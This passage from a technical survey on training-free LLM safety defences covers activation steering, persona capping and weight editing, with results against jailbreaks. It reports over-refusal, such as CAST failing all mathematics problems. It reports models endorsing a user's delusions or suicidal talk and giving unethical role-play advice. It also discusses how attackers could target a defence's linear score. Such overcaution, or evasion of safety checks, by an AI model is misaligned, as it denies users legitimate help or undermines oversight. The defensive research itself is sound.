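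The similarity is essentially the absolute value of the cosine between the activation $h$ and the condition vector $c$, though the method also squashes one of the quantities so it behaves more predictably. For $h = (3,4)$ and $c = (1,0)$, the cosine is $3/5 = 0.6$, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so steering would turn on.

To make the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues paired 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies. They made the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of harmless ones. For both vectors, they took the first principal component.

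A search then tries many combinations of layer, threshold and whether steering turns on above or below the threshold, and keeps the one that best separates harmful from harmless prompts. It tries both sides of the threshold because harmful prompts are sometimes less similar to the condition vector than harmless ones. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search chose to check similarity at layer 7 and steer when it fell below 0.048. So CAST fits a threshold, though it doesn't use gradient training.

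According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the official software checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt, and the search covers only the earlier layers. If the condition is met, steering continues for the whole reply.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from a collection called Sorry-Bench and 500 everyday instructions. These are the refusal rates for three of their models:

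| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: with CAST | Harmless: before | Harmless: with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the same harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. CAST therefore brought weakly aligned models to about the level of a safety-trained one, at least for plain requests.

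Developers can also combine conditions, for example to make the model refuse anything that looks like hate speech or a request for legal advice. They can also reverse the comparison, so that the model refuses everything except, say, health questions. This worked even for categories that Lee and colleagues had not used to build the condition, and it worked best when the permitted topic was very different from the others. Rules that add refusal for some topics and remove it for others can interfere with each other.

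CAST did much worse against jailbreaks. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested it against seven attacks in *AdaSteer*. CAST lowered the attack success rate from 62% to 37% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 70% to 66% for Gemma-2-9B and from 59% to 58% for Qwen2.5-7B. They explain that CAST learns to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones, while a jailbreak is written to look harmless.

Sheng and colleagues tested the same three models with mostly the same attacks, and CAST stopped many more of them, with attack success rates of 19% to 33%. But in their test, all three models got every mathematics problem wrong, which Sheng and colleagues believe happened because the condition classified the problems as harmful. Lee and colleagues' recipe fits the condition to harmful prompts and everyday instructions, so it doesn't specify how mathematics should be classified. Sheng and colleagues'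 threshold was probably looser than the other group's, which would explain why CAST caught more jailbreaks but also flagged mathematics.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes a similar problem with using CAST to reduce toxic language. When the condition was strict, CAST didn't steer the model on most prompts, so raising the steering strength made little difference.

A better detector can replace the condition vector. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* uses a linear probe to decide once per prompt whether to steer Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention. The probe only detects harm, and the steering vector is still a difference of means. Steering this way lowered the success rate of GCG suffixes, optimised separately for each of 100 prompts, from 22% to 6%.

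### AdaSteer: strength from two measurements

AdaSteer replaces the switch with a strength that varies continuously. Zhao, Guo and colleagues start from three groups of prompts: harmful ones that the model refuses, harmful ones that it answers, and harmless ones that it answers. Two differences of means give the directions:

$$d_R = \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmful, answered}}, \qquad d_H = \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}} - \mu_{\text{harmful, answered}}$$

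The rejection direction $d_R$ comes from comparing prompts that are all harmful, so it should isolate refusal. The harmfulness direction $d_H$ comes from comparing prompts that the model answers, so it should isolate harm. Despite its name, $d_H$ points towards harmless prompts.

For a new prompt, the software measures how far the activation lies along each direction, starting from the mean of the harmful prompts that the model answers. Call these positions $p_R$ and $p_H$. Two straight lines turn them into strengths:

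$$\lambda_r = w_r\, p_R + b_r, \qquad \lambda_c = w_c\, p_H + b_c$$

The first strength pushes towards refusal and grows as the prompt lies further from refusal. The second pushes towards compliance and grows as the prompt looks more harmless. To fit the lines, the researchers recorded how hard they had to push particular prompts before the model changed its answer. They then adjusted the coefficients with a search on a small set of jailbreak prompts that did not appear in the tests. AdaSteer therefore fits only four parameters besides the directions.

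The measurements for Llama-3.1-8B show why one direction isn't enough:

| Prompts the model answers | $p_R$ | $p_H$ | Push to refuse, $\lambda_r$ | Push to comply, $\lambda_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN jailbreaks | −75 | −17 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| GCG jailbreaks | −26 | −17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Everyday instructions (AlpacaEval) | −51 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | −41 | 18 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

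The AutoDAN prompts lie further from refusal than the harmless prompts do, so a constant push strong enough to make the model refuse them would make it refuse the harmless prompts too. GCG prompts and everyday instructions get almost the same push toward refusal, and only the second measurement distinguishes them.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues describe AdaSteer as steering along two directions, but their formula for the second steering vector is

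$$v_H = d_R\,(d_R^\top d_H)$$

The part in brackets is a single number, so $v_H$ lies along $d_R$. The method therefore measures two things about a prompt but pushes the activations along only one line, with the harmfulness measurement acting as a brake. This fits one of the paper's own experiments, in which replacing $v_H$ with the reversed rejection vector gave broadly similar results.

AdaSteer lowered the average success rate of seven attacks from 62% to 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 59% to 8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 70% to 14% for Gemma-2-9B. Over-refusal, averaged over XSTest and a similar set, OKTest, fell from 6% to 2% for Llama and from 14% to 7% for Gemma, but rose from 5% to 9% for Qwen. It is unusual for a defence to lower both errors, but AdaSteer can because its second push can undo refusals that the model would have made by itself.

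The brake mainly affects harmless prompts. Without it, attack success rates stayed the same or fell slightly, but over-refusal rose to 26% for Llama and 20% for Qwen, and Gemma's win rate on everyday instructions fell from 48% to 33%. The researchers also report gains for Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but did not test larger ones.

### AlphaSteer: no push where harmless prompts lie

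AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, multiplies the activation by a matrix to get the push:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

They want $\Delta h$ to be zero for harmless prompts and equal to the refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones. Suppose that activations have two numbers, that harmless ones lie along $(1,0)$ and that harmful ones lie near $(1,1)$. The two requirements are

$$\Delta \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = 0, \qquad \Delta \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = r$$

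The first requirement makes the first column of $\Delta$ zero, and the second requirement then makes the second column $r$. So $\Delta h = y\,r$ for any activation $h = (x, y)$. The steering depends only on $y$ because $y$ is zero in every harmless activation.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, so the method finds the unused directions by calculation:

1. Put the harmless activations side by side as the columns of a matrix $H_b$. Its null space is the set of vectors $x$ with $x^\top H_b = 0$, meaning the directions in which harmless activations have no component. In the example, this is the direction $(0,1)$.
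2. Build a projection matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of an activation in the null space. In the example, $P$ turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ into $(0,1)$.
3. Fit a matrix $\tilde\Delta$ that turns the projected harmful activations $P H_m$ into copies of $r$, with a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers small. The final matrix is $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$.

The last step is linear regression, and it has an exact solution:

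$$\tilde\Delta = R H_m^\top P^\top \left(P H_m H_m^\top P^\top + \beta P P^\top\right)^{+}$$

Here every column of $R$ is $r$, $\beta$ is the size of the penalty, and the raised plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that lack one. AlphaSteer doesn't change the language model's weights or use gradient descent, but it fits far more numbers than the other methods.

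It doesn't need as many as it appears to, though. Because all the columns of $R$ are the same, the solution always has the form

$$\Delta = r\,w^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h' = h + \lambda\,(w^\top h)\,r$$

for some vector $w$, which is $(0,1)$ in the example. AlphaSteer is therefore fixed steering with its strength set by a linear score, much like a probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, a full $\Delta$ has about 17 million numbers per layer, while $w$ and $r$ have 4,096 each. Sheng and colleagues count a full matrix multiplication in every steered layer as the cost of the method, but a single weighted sum and a vector addition would give the same result.

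The main weakness is that a harmless prompt and a jailbreak with the same score get the same push, whatever the value of $\lambda$. For example, a harmless prompt at $(1, 0.3)$ has a score of 0.3, so it gets 30% of the push that a typical harmful prompt gets. That may be enough to cause a refusal if the model was already close to refusing. Such a prompt might ask how to kill a Python process, which shares some features with harmful requests that most everyday instructions lack.

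In practice, even ordinary harmless prompts don't score exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues used more than 14,000 harmless prompts, whose activations together left no direction completely unused, so they treated the least-used 60% of directions as unused. They also used 2,000 harmful prompts. Half were jailbreaks, but none used the attack types in the main tests. The fit took 90 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B.

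The table gives their results on three models, always in the order Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attack success rates are averages over seven attacks, and the mathematics scores come from 100 GSM8K problems.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52%, 79%, 75% | 8%, 3%, 18% | 81%, 96%, 79% |
| Fixed steering | 0%, 0%, 1% | 96%, 28%, 94% | 65%, 1%, 0% |
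| Jailbreak Antidote | 23%, 53%, 56% | 15%, 11%, 29% | 81%, 78%, 68% |
| CAST | 19%, 33%, 27% | 10%, 6%, 24% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 8%, 3%, 2% | 9%, 4%, 21% | 84%, 95%, 79% |

AlphaSteer stops nearly as many attacks as fixed steering and adds only one to three percentage points of over-refusal. The harmless prompts used in the fit included 900 mathematics problems, which might have given AlphaSteer an unfair advantage over CAST, but when Sheng and colleagues removed them, Llama's mathematics score didn't change and Qwen's fell only from 95% to 91%. The directions that everyday instructions don't use seem to be mostly unused in mathematics too.

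A linear score may also be a safer choice than a more flexible one. When a small neural network replaced the linear map, Llama resisted slightly more attacks but refused 36% of harmless XSTest prompts. The researchers suspect that the network fitted its examples too closely.

The strength still needs careful tuning. Sheng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for Llama, 0.45 for Qwen and 0.14 for Gemma. FlipAttack disguises a request by reversing its letters or words, and one version of it succeeded against Llama 98% of the time at $\lambda = 0.4$, 51% at 0.45 and 1% at 0.5. This steep drop is consistent with a threshold that the push has to cross. A slightly stranger disguise, with a slightly lower score, might therefore get through at the chosen setting.

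Sheng and colleagues also ran GCG on the Llama model, with full access to the steering when it was applied. The attack succeeded on 42.5% of requests without a defence, 20.5% with fixed steering and 4.5% with AlphaSteer. However, they ran only 200 optimisation steps and optimised for compliance, not specifically for a lower $w^\top h$. An attacker who knew that this single linear score controlled the defence could target it directly.

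## Steering towards the assistant persona or a safe alternative

The steering methods described so far all push the model towards refusal. That only helps when there is a request to refuse, and some harmful conversations don't contain one. For example, a lonely user may tell a chatbot that it is the only friend they need, and the model may agree. One method from 2026 instead steers the model to stay in its usual character as a helpful assistant, and another steers it to add safe suggestions to its refusals.

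### The Assistant Axis

Pre-training teaches a model to imitate all kinds of writers, and later training teaches it to write as one character, the assistant. Many jailbreaks work by asking the model to play a different character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that measures how far a model has moved away from the assistant. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

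They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. Averaging the residual stream over all the tokens of the replies gave them a vector for each role. The models also answered the questions as themselves. The Assistant Axis is a difference of means:

$$v = \mu_{\text{default}} - \mu_{\text{roles}}$$

The second mean covers only replies in which the model fully took on the role, according to a judge model. Because the activations come from the reply rather than the end of the prompt, the axis reflects how the model is writing, whereas a refusal direction reflects whether it is about to decline.

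The researchers also looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most. Bards and ghosts were at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default assistant very near the consultants' end. This direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant, though a list with fewer characters like ghosts might have given a different result. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast only as a scale for measuring shifts and doesn't treat it as the one true assistant direction.

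Lu and colleagues tested steering along the axis on 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play someone likely to help with harm. Without steering, these succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same harmful questions without a role. Adding the axis at a middle layer greatly reduced harmful replies, while refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The models mostly answered a harmless version of the question instead. When Llama played an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. After steering, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

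Subtracting the axis made the models take on roles more fully. Qwen normally gave its own name even when told to be a debugger, but after steering it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical prose.

### Where the axis comes from

Part of the axis seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and added it to the corresponding base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which only continue text. After an opening such as "My job is to", the steered models more often wrote as a therapist or consultant and less often described a religious purpose. The direction was therefore already linked to helpful human professions, and post-training presumably added other associations, such as being an AI.

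A second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers ran chat Gemma's role-played replies through base Gemma, and the two models' vectors for each role had cosine similarities above 0.99. But both models processed the same text, and any good language model has to represent the difference between a ghost's monologue and a consultant's report.

### Persona drift

Models can also leave the assistant persona without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. They had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near their default when helping with coding and writing, except for some drift in Gemma during writing help. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

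The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, although "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Ordinary questions could also bring a model back to the assistant range. In one conversation, Qwen, playing an insider-trading broker, consistently gave unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

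Moving a model away from the assistant persona makes harmful replies more likely, but the effect depends on the new character. Qwen gave more harmful replies as a demon than as an angel, although the two are about equally far from the assistant. Across many roles, the correlation between a model's position relative to the assistant after one turn and its rate of harmful replies in the next was 0.39 to 0.52.

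*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found that some drift during coding too. Its sessions were much longer, and the model worked through many steps by itself. It measured drift by looking at the model's style and what the model said about its identity. This doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' result, which was for short coding conversations.

### Activation capping

Adding the axis all the time could damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues add it only when needed, and only as much as needed. They call this activation capping:

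$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection, which measures how far the activation $h$ lies along the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose $v = (0,1)$, $\tau = 2$ and $h = (3, 0.5)$. The projection is 0.5, which is 1.5 too low, so the formula adds $1.5v$ and the activation becomes $(3, 2)$. An activation of $(3, 2.6)$ stays the same because its projection is already above 2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows that the corrected projection equals $\tau$ exactly because $v$ has length 1.

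CAST, described above, switches a fixed push on or off for the whole reply, while capping adjusts the push at every token. The push shrinks to zero as the projection approaches the threshold. The name "capping" is a little confusing because the method sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this operation a floor and uses "cap" for a maximum.

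To choose $\tau$, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of the default and role-played replies and tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and was close to the average for default assistant replies. Those replies lie near the top of the axis, so the percentiles are presumably counted down from the top.

If the threshold is the average for normal replies, about half of those replies would probably fall below it and get at least a small push. Capping would then intervene more often than Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, suggests. Anthropic calls it a "light-touch" method that acts only when activations leave their normal range.

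Capping was useful only when it covered several layers at once. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They reduced harmful replies to the role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% ("roughly 50%" in Anthropic's summary). A 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35% of these jailbreaks working, given their success rates without a defence.

The capped models did about as well as before on four tests of ability, and slightly better on some:

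- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions
- MMLU Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam
- GSM8K, the school mathematics problems
- EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence

The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests and jailbreaks, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be on new ones. They tested capping on only two models and one family of jailbreaks. An attack that hides a request in program code may not change the model's character, so capping might not stop it. The benchmarks also leave out fiction and harmless role-play, where holding a model near its assistant persona seems most likely to do damage. However, the capped Qwen still played the insider-trading broker while refusing the harmful requests or suggesting ethical alternatives.

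### Delusions and suicidal thoughts

The case studies cover harms that refusal methods aren't designed for. In one, a user became convinced that they were awakening a conscious AI and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model hedged about AI consciousness and encouraged healthier behaviour.

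In another, a simulated user grew attached to Llama, said they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, and finally spoke of leaving the world behind. Without capping, Llama endorsed the idea. With capping, it recognised the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. Qwen behaved similarly with an increasingly isolated user. Without capping, it promised to be with the user forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

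These are a few conversations that went badly, and some might have gone better in a rerun even without capping. The replays also kept the user's original messages, so the user never responded to the capped model's calmer replies. The changes are in the right direction, but they don't show how often capping would help real users.

### Other languages

A threshold set in English doesn't suit other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed an axis for the assistant persona in Qwen for each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, while two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.97. The model's default state fell below the English threshold in all 30 other languages, and usually furthest below in those with the least text online. Capping at the English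 threshold would therefore shift the model's activations even during ordinary replies in the other languages, though Yoo and colleagues didn't test how that affects the text.

The direction transfers across languages better than the threshold does. In nine languages, steering towards the assistant reduced harmful replies to a role-playing jailbreak from 51% to 23%. At this steering strength, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own axis.

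### ALTSTEER: refuse, then offer something else

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, start from a different complaint, that steered models often produce little more than "I can't answer that". Their method first decides whether to steer. It measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's last activation and a refusal vector in each of the $L$ layers, then takes the average:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \cos\big(h^l(x),\, v_{\text{ref}}^l\big)$$

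Steering turns on if the score is above zero. Like AdaSteer's rejection direction, the refusal vector contrasts harmful prompts the model refuses with harmful ones it answers. The score therefore shows whether the model already leans towards refusing. On Llama-3.1-8B, it detected 77% of harmful prompts, and 96% of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

A second vector represents the difference between a helpful refusal and a bare one. Kwon and colleagues gave the model the same harmful requests twice, once with an instruction to refuse, explain why and suggest a safe alternative, and once with an instruction to refuse in one sentence. They took the difference between the mean activations and removed the part along the refusal vector. For example, if the refusal vector is $(0,2)$ and the difference is $(3,1)$, this leaves $(3,0)$.

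The strengths of the two vectors change as the model writes. At token $i$ of at most $T = 512$, they are

$$\lambda_{\text{ref}} = a\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}} = b\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

For Llama, $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1$, so the refusal vector starts at strength 1.5 and the alternative vector at 1. By token 128, the strengths are 0.75 and 1.5, so the reply should begin with a refusal and move on to something useful. In practice, the activations stopped pointing towards refusal after about 25 tokens, at about the point where the replies turned to what the model could offer.

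The main tests used 1,345 harmful requests from four collections, most of them without jailbreaks. GPT-4o graded the replies. "Leaked" means that a reply that offered an alternative also contained details that could help with the harmful goal.

| Model | Refused | Offered an alternative | Share of those that leaked | Safe alternatives, of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
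| Llama-3.1-8B with ALTSTEER | 84% | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ALTSTEER | 91% | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% |

ALTSTEER made Llama's refusals much more informative but no more frequent, as expected from a method that steers only when the model already leans towards refusal. A jailbreak that suppresses the refusal signal would probably also prevent ALTSTEER from activating. Qwen already offered alternatives most of the time, so it had little room to improve. ALTSTEER raised the share of harmful requests that Mistral-7B refused only from 42% to 51% on one collection and from 43% to 46% on another.

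The method had little effect on how the two main models handled harmless requests. Llama answered 93.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts both with and without the method, and Qwen's rate fell from 96.8% to 95.2%. Mathematics scores barely changed.

### Is a redirected answer better than a refusal?

Alternatives that leaked harmful details rose from about 2% to 13% of all Llama's replies, based on multiplying the last two columns of the table. The real increase in harm may be smaller, because the grader checked for leaks only in replies that offered an alternative, so the 2% leaves out Llama's outright harmful answers. Still, a longer reply has more room for harmful details. Steering with the alternative vector alone made this worse, with leaks in 25% of alternatives. In one case, the model declined to write a script for attacking software and then offered a "toy" version of an attack.

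Steering along the Assistant Axis has a similar problem. In response to a jailbreak prompt about self-harm as a form of protest, the steered Gemma model wrote that "sometimes more drastic measures are necessary" before it recommended seeking help. A flat refusal with a helpline number would have been much safer.

Steering towards a safe alternative is a reasonable goal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, with larger penalties for more severe unsafe output. Human and automated graders preferred the results to those of refusal training, and the remaining failures were less severe. But this required reinforcement learning with a reward for safe output, whereas steering with a vector includes no check that the alternative it encourages is safe.

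A simple prompt may also work. Kwon and colleagues let Llama reply, detected bare refusals by their wording, and then asked the model to add a related safe guideline. This produced refusals with alternatives at least as often as ALTSTEER on all four collections (90% against 79% on AdvBench), though they don't report how often the rewritten replies leaked. The method averaged 1.6 model calls per request, but the average should be much closer to one in ordinary traffic, where few requests lead to a refusal.

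Sometimes a model gives a redirected answer without telling the user that it is declining the request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users see refusals, describes one type of answer that gives general information without usable detail and so creates "an illusion of compliance". Such an answer may be pleasant to read, but a novelist or security researcher might not realise that the model had withheld something.

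Graders also disagree about what to call a reply that offers a safe alternative without declining the original request:

| Grading method | How it counts the reply |
|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | As an answer |
| Lu and colleagues' judge | As harmless, separate from refusals |
| XSTest instructions, as Kwon and colleagues used them | As a full refusal |
| *Let Them Down Easy!* | As a kind of refusal |

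Phrase matching would count a safe redirection of a harmful request as a successful attack, making the method look worse than it is. It would make the method look better than it is on harmless requests, because a reply can fail to answer the question without containing an apology. For example, someone who asks how to smash a piñata might get advice on decorating one.

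## Editing or reweighting parameters without training

Activation steering needs software that changes the model's activations each time the model runs. A developer can instead edit the weights once so that the model produces similar changes by itself. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steer2Edit* that optimised serving software usually expects a fixed sequence of calculations, which steering interrupts. An edited model keeps the original sequence and speed. It also needs no defence prompt, so a user who controls the system prompt can't delete the defence, although anyone who holds the weights can still undo it.

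A developer who edits a model's weights loses the ability to adjust the change for each request. The edited weights process every prompt, whereas CAST can leave steering off for a harmless one. A company that wants a strict model for the public and a looser one for hospital toxicologists would need two copies of the weights.

Fixed steering is also hard to store in the weights. It adds the same vector whatever the input, which a layer could do with a bias, a constant added to its output. But many models, including Llama, have no bias where their layers write to the residual stream. They have only matrices, which multiply their input, so anything a matrix adds changes in size or sign with that input.

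### Rank-One Safety Injection

Abu Shairah and colleagues published the simplest such edit, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), in August 2025. It takes the refusal direction, scaled to length 1 and written $\hat{s}$, and changes every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^\top$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the mean of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. "Rank-one" means that the added matrix can change the output along only one line, in this case $\hat{s}$.

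Suppose that $W$ has rows $(1,2)$ and $(3,0)$, that $\hat{s} = (0,1)$ and that $\alpha = 0.1$. The mean row is $(2,1)$, so

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3.2 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(1,1)$, the output changes from $(3,3)$ to $(3,3.3)$, which moves it $0.3$ towards refusal. For the input $(-1,1)$, the output changes from $(1,-3)$ to $(1,-3.1)$, which moves it $0.1$ away from refusal.

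The size of the push is $\alpha$ times $\bar{w}^\top x$, the average of the numbers in the matrix's ordinary output. In the example, those averages are 3 and $-1$. Abu Shairah and colleagues reason that the edit steers an average input towards refusal, but this is true only if $\bar{w}^\top x$ is positive for that input. Nothing in the formula connects $\bar{w}^\top x$ with harm, so the case for ROSI has to come from experiments. AlphaSteer's push has the same form, a fixed direction multiplied by a linear score, but AlphaSteer fits the score to stay near zero on harmless prompts.

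The table gives some of the results. Llama Guard 3 graded replies to 550 plain harmful requests, so the first column probably shows the share of safe replies. The harmless requests are everyday instructions from Alpaca. The Dolphin models are "uncensored".

| Model | Safe on harmful requests | Harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
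| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Dolphin, Llama-3.2-1B | 23.5% → 46.0% | 100% → 99.4% | 98.5% → 88.9% |
| Dolphin, Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0% → 86.0% | 100% → 99.6% | 96.7% → 70.4% |
| Dolphin, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 94.0% → 82.8% |

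ROSI made all nine aligned models safer on plain requests, and most of them lost little. MMLU scores moved by at most 0.6 points, though scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 2 to 4 points on four models. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost the most. It refused 8.6% of harmless requests after the edit, up from 1.4%. If these rates carried over to traffic with one harmful request in 100, editing this model would cause about 80 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where the losses would probably be larger.

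The uncensored models refuse so little that the difference between their activations on harmful and harmless prompts isn't a usable refusal direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore gave them a system prompt ordering them to refuse, measured the direction, edited the weights and then removed the prompt. Without the temporary prompt, the edit made three of the four Dolphin models less safe. For example, the safety score of the one based on Qwen2.5-3B fell from 50.0% to 33.6%.

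The edited 8-billion-parameter Dolphin model reached 100% on plain requests but still complied with 82.3% of DAN role-play prompts, down from 90.3% before the edit. The paper calls the model fully re-aligned because of its result on plain requests, but that description is too generous.

Finding the direction takes very little data. With one pair of prompts instead of 50, Qwen2.5-3B still improved from 89.8% to 99.1%. The source of the prompts can matter more than their number. On Arabic requests, Yi-6B improved from 34.6% to 77.8% with a direction from English prompts, but only to 50.9% with one from Arabic prompts. Qwen2.5-14B resisted jailbreaks better with a direction from the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family than with its own. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may represent safety more distinctly, although it was more vulnerable than the smaller model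 before any edit.

### Strengthening the parts that already favour refusal

ROSI treats every matrix alike. Steer2Edit, the method of Sun and colleagues, works on single attention heads and single MLP neurons, and edits only those that have something to do with refusal. It first computes a direction $v$ for each block of each layer, from the difference between the block's average output in replies that refuse and in replies that don't. Each component with weights $W$ then gets its own rank-one edit:

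$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat{v}\,\hat{k}^\top, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{W^\top \hat{v}}{\lVert W^\top \hat{v}\rVert}$$

The choice of $\hat{k}$ makes the push proportional to what the component already writes along $\hat{v}$. With the matrix from the last example and $\hat{v} = (0,1)$, $W^\top\hat{v}$ is the second row, $(3,0)$, so $\hat{k} = (1,0)$. The component already wrote $+3$ along $\hat{v}$ for the input $(1,1)$, which now gets a push of $+\lambda$. It wrote $-3$ for the input $(-1,1)$, which gets $-\lambda$. The sign of the push still depends on the input, but only through what the component already writes along $\hat{v}$.

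The strength $\lambda$ depends on $g$, the cosine similarity between $v$ and the component's output for its average input:

$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - a,\ 0)}{b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ control how many components change and by how much. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, a component with $g = 0.5$ gets $\lambda = 1$, one with $g = 0.15$ doesn't change, and one with $g = -0.35$ gets $\lambda = -0.5$. A negative $\lambda$ weakens a component whose output usually points away from refusal. So on the average input, every edit pushes the model towards refusal, which ROSI can't guarantee.

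Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B against two kinds of adversarial suffix. At equal scores on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, they report 17.2% better safety than the strongest steering method they tried, though one steering method did about as well on Mistral. The safety edits were concentrated in a few attention heads. They didn't compare Steer2Edit with AdaSteer or AlphaSteer, which also adjust the steering to the input, so the improvement might come more from that adjustment than from storing the edit in the weights.

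### Weakening the weights that respond to bad orders

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) looked for weights that matter when a model receives a particular kind of bad instruction, and turned those weights down. They tested instructions to lie and to give sexist answers. These tasks measure whether a model resists a bad instruction, and are not general tests of refusal. For example, a model told to lie about the capital of France passes by saying "Paris".

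The edit needs only forward passes:

1. Write pairs of prompts with the same content, one asking for the bad behaviour and one for the good. For lying, the basic set asks for false and truthful answers to 25 general-knowledge questions.
2. Run the model on both sets. Every matrix takes in a list of numbers, and each place in that list is an input channel. For each channel, compute the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) over the tokens of a prompt, then average over the prompts in each set. Call the averages $n^F$ for false and $n^T$ for truthful.
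3. Compute a contrast for each channel $j$:

$$c_j = \frac{r\,n_j^F - n_j^T}{1 + r}$$

4. Give each weight the score $|W_{ij}|\,c_j$, select the highest-scoring 4% in each matrix, and multiply them by $1 + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is negative.

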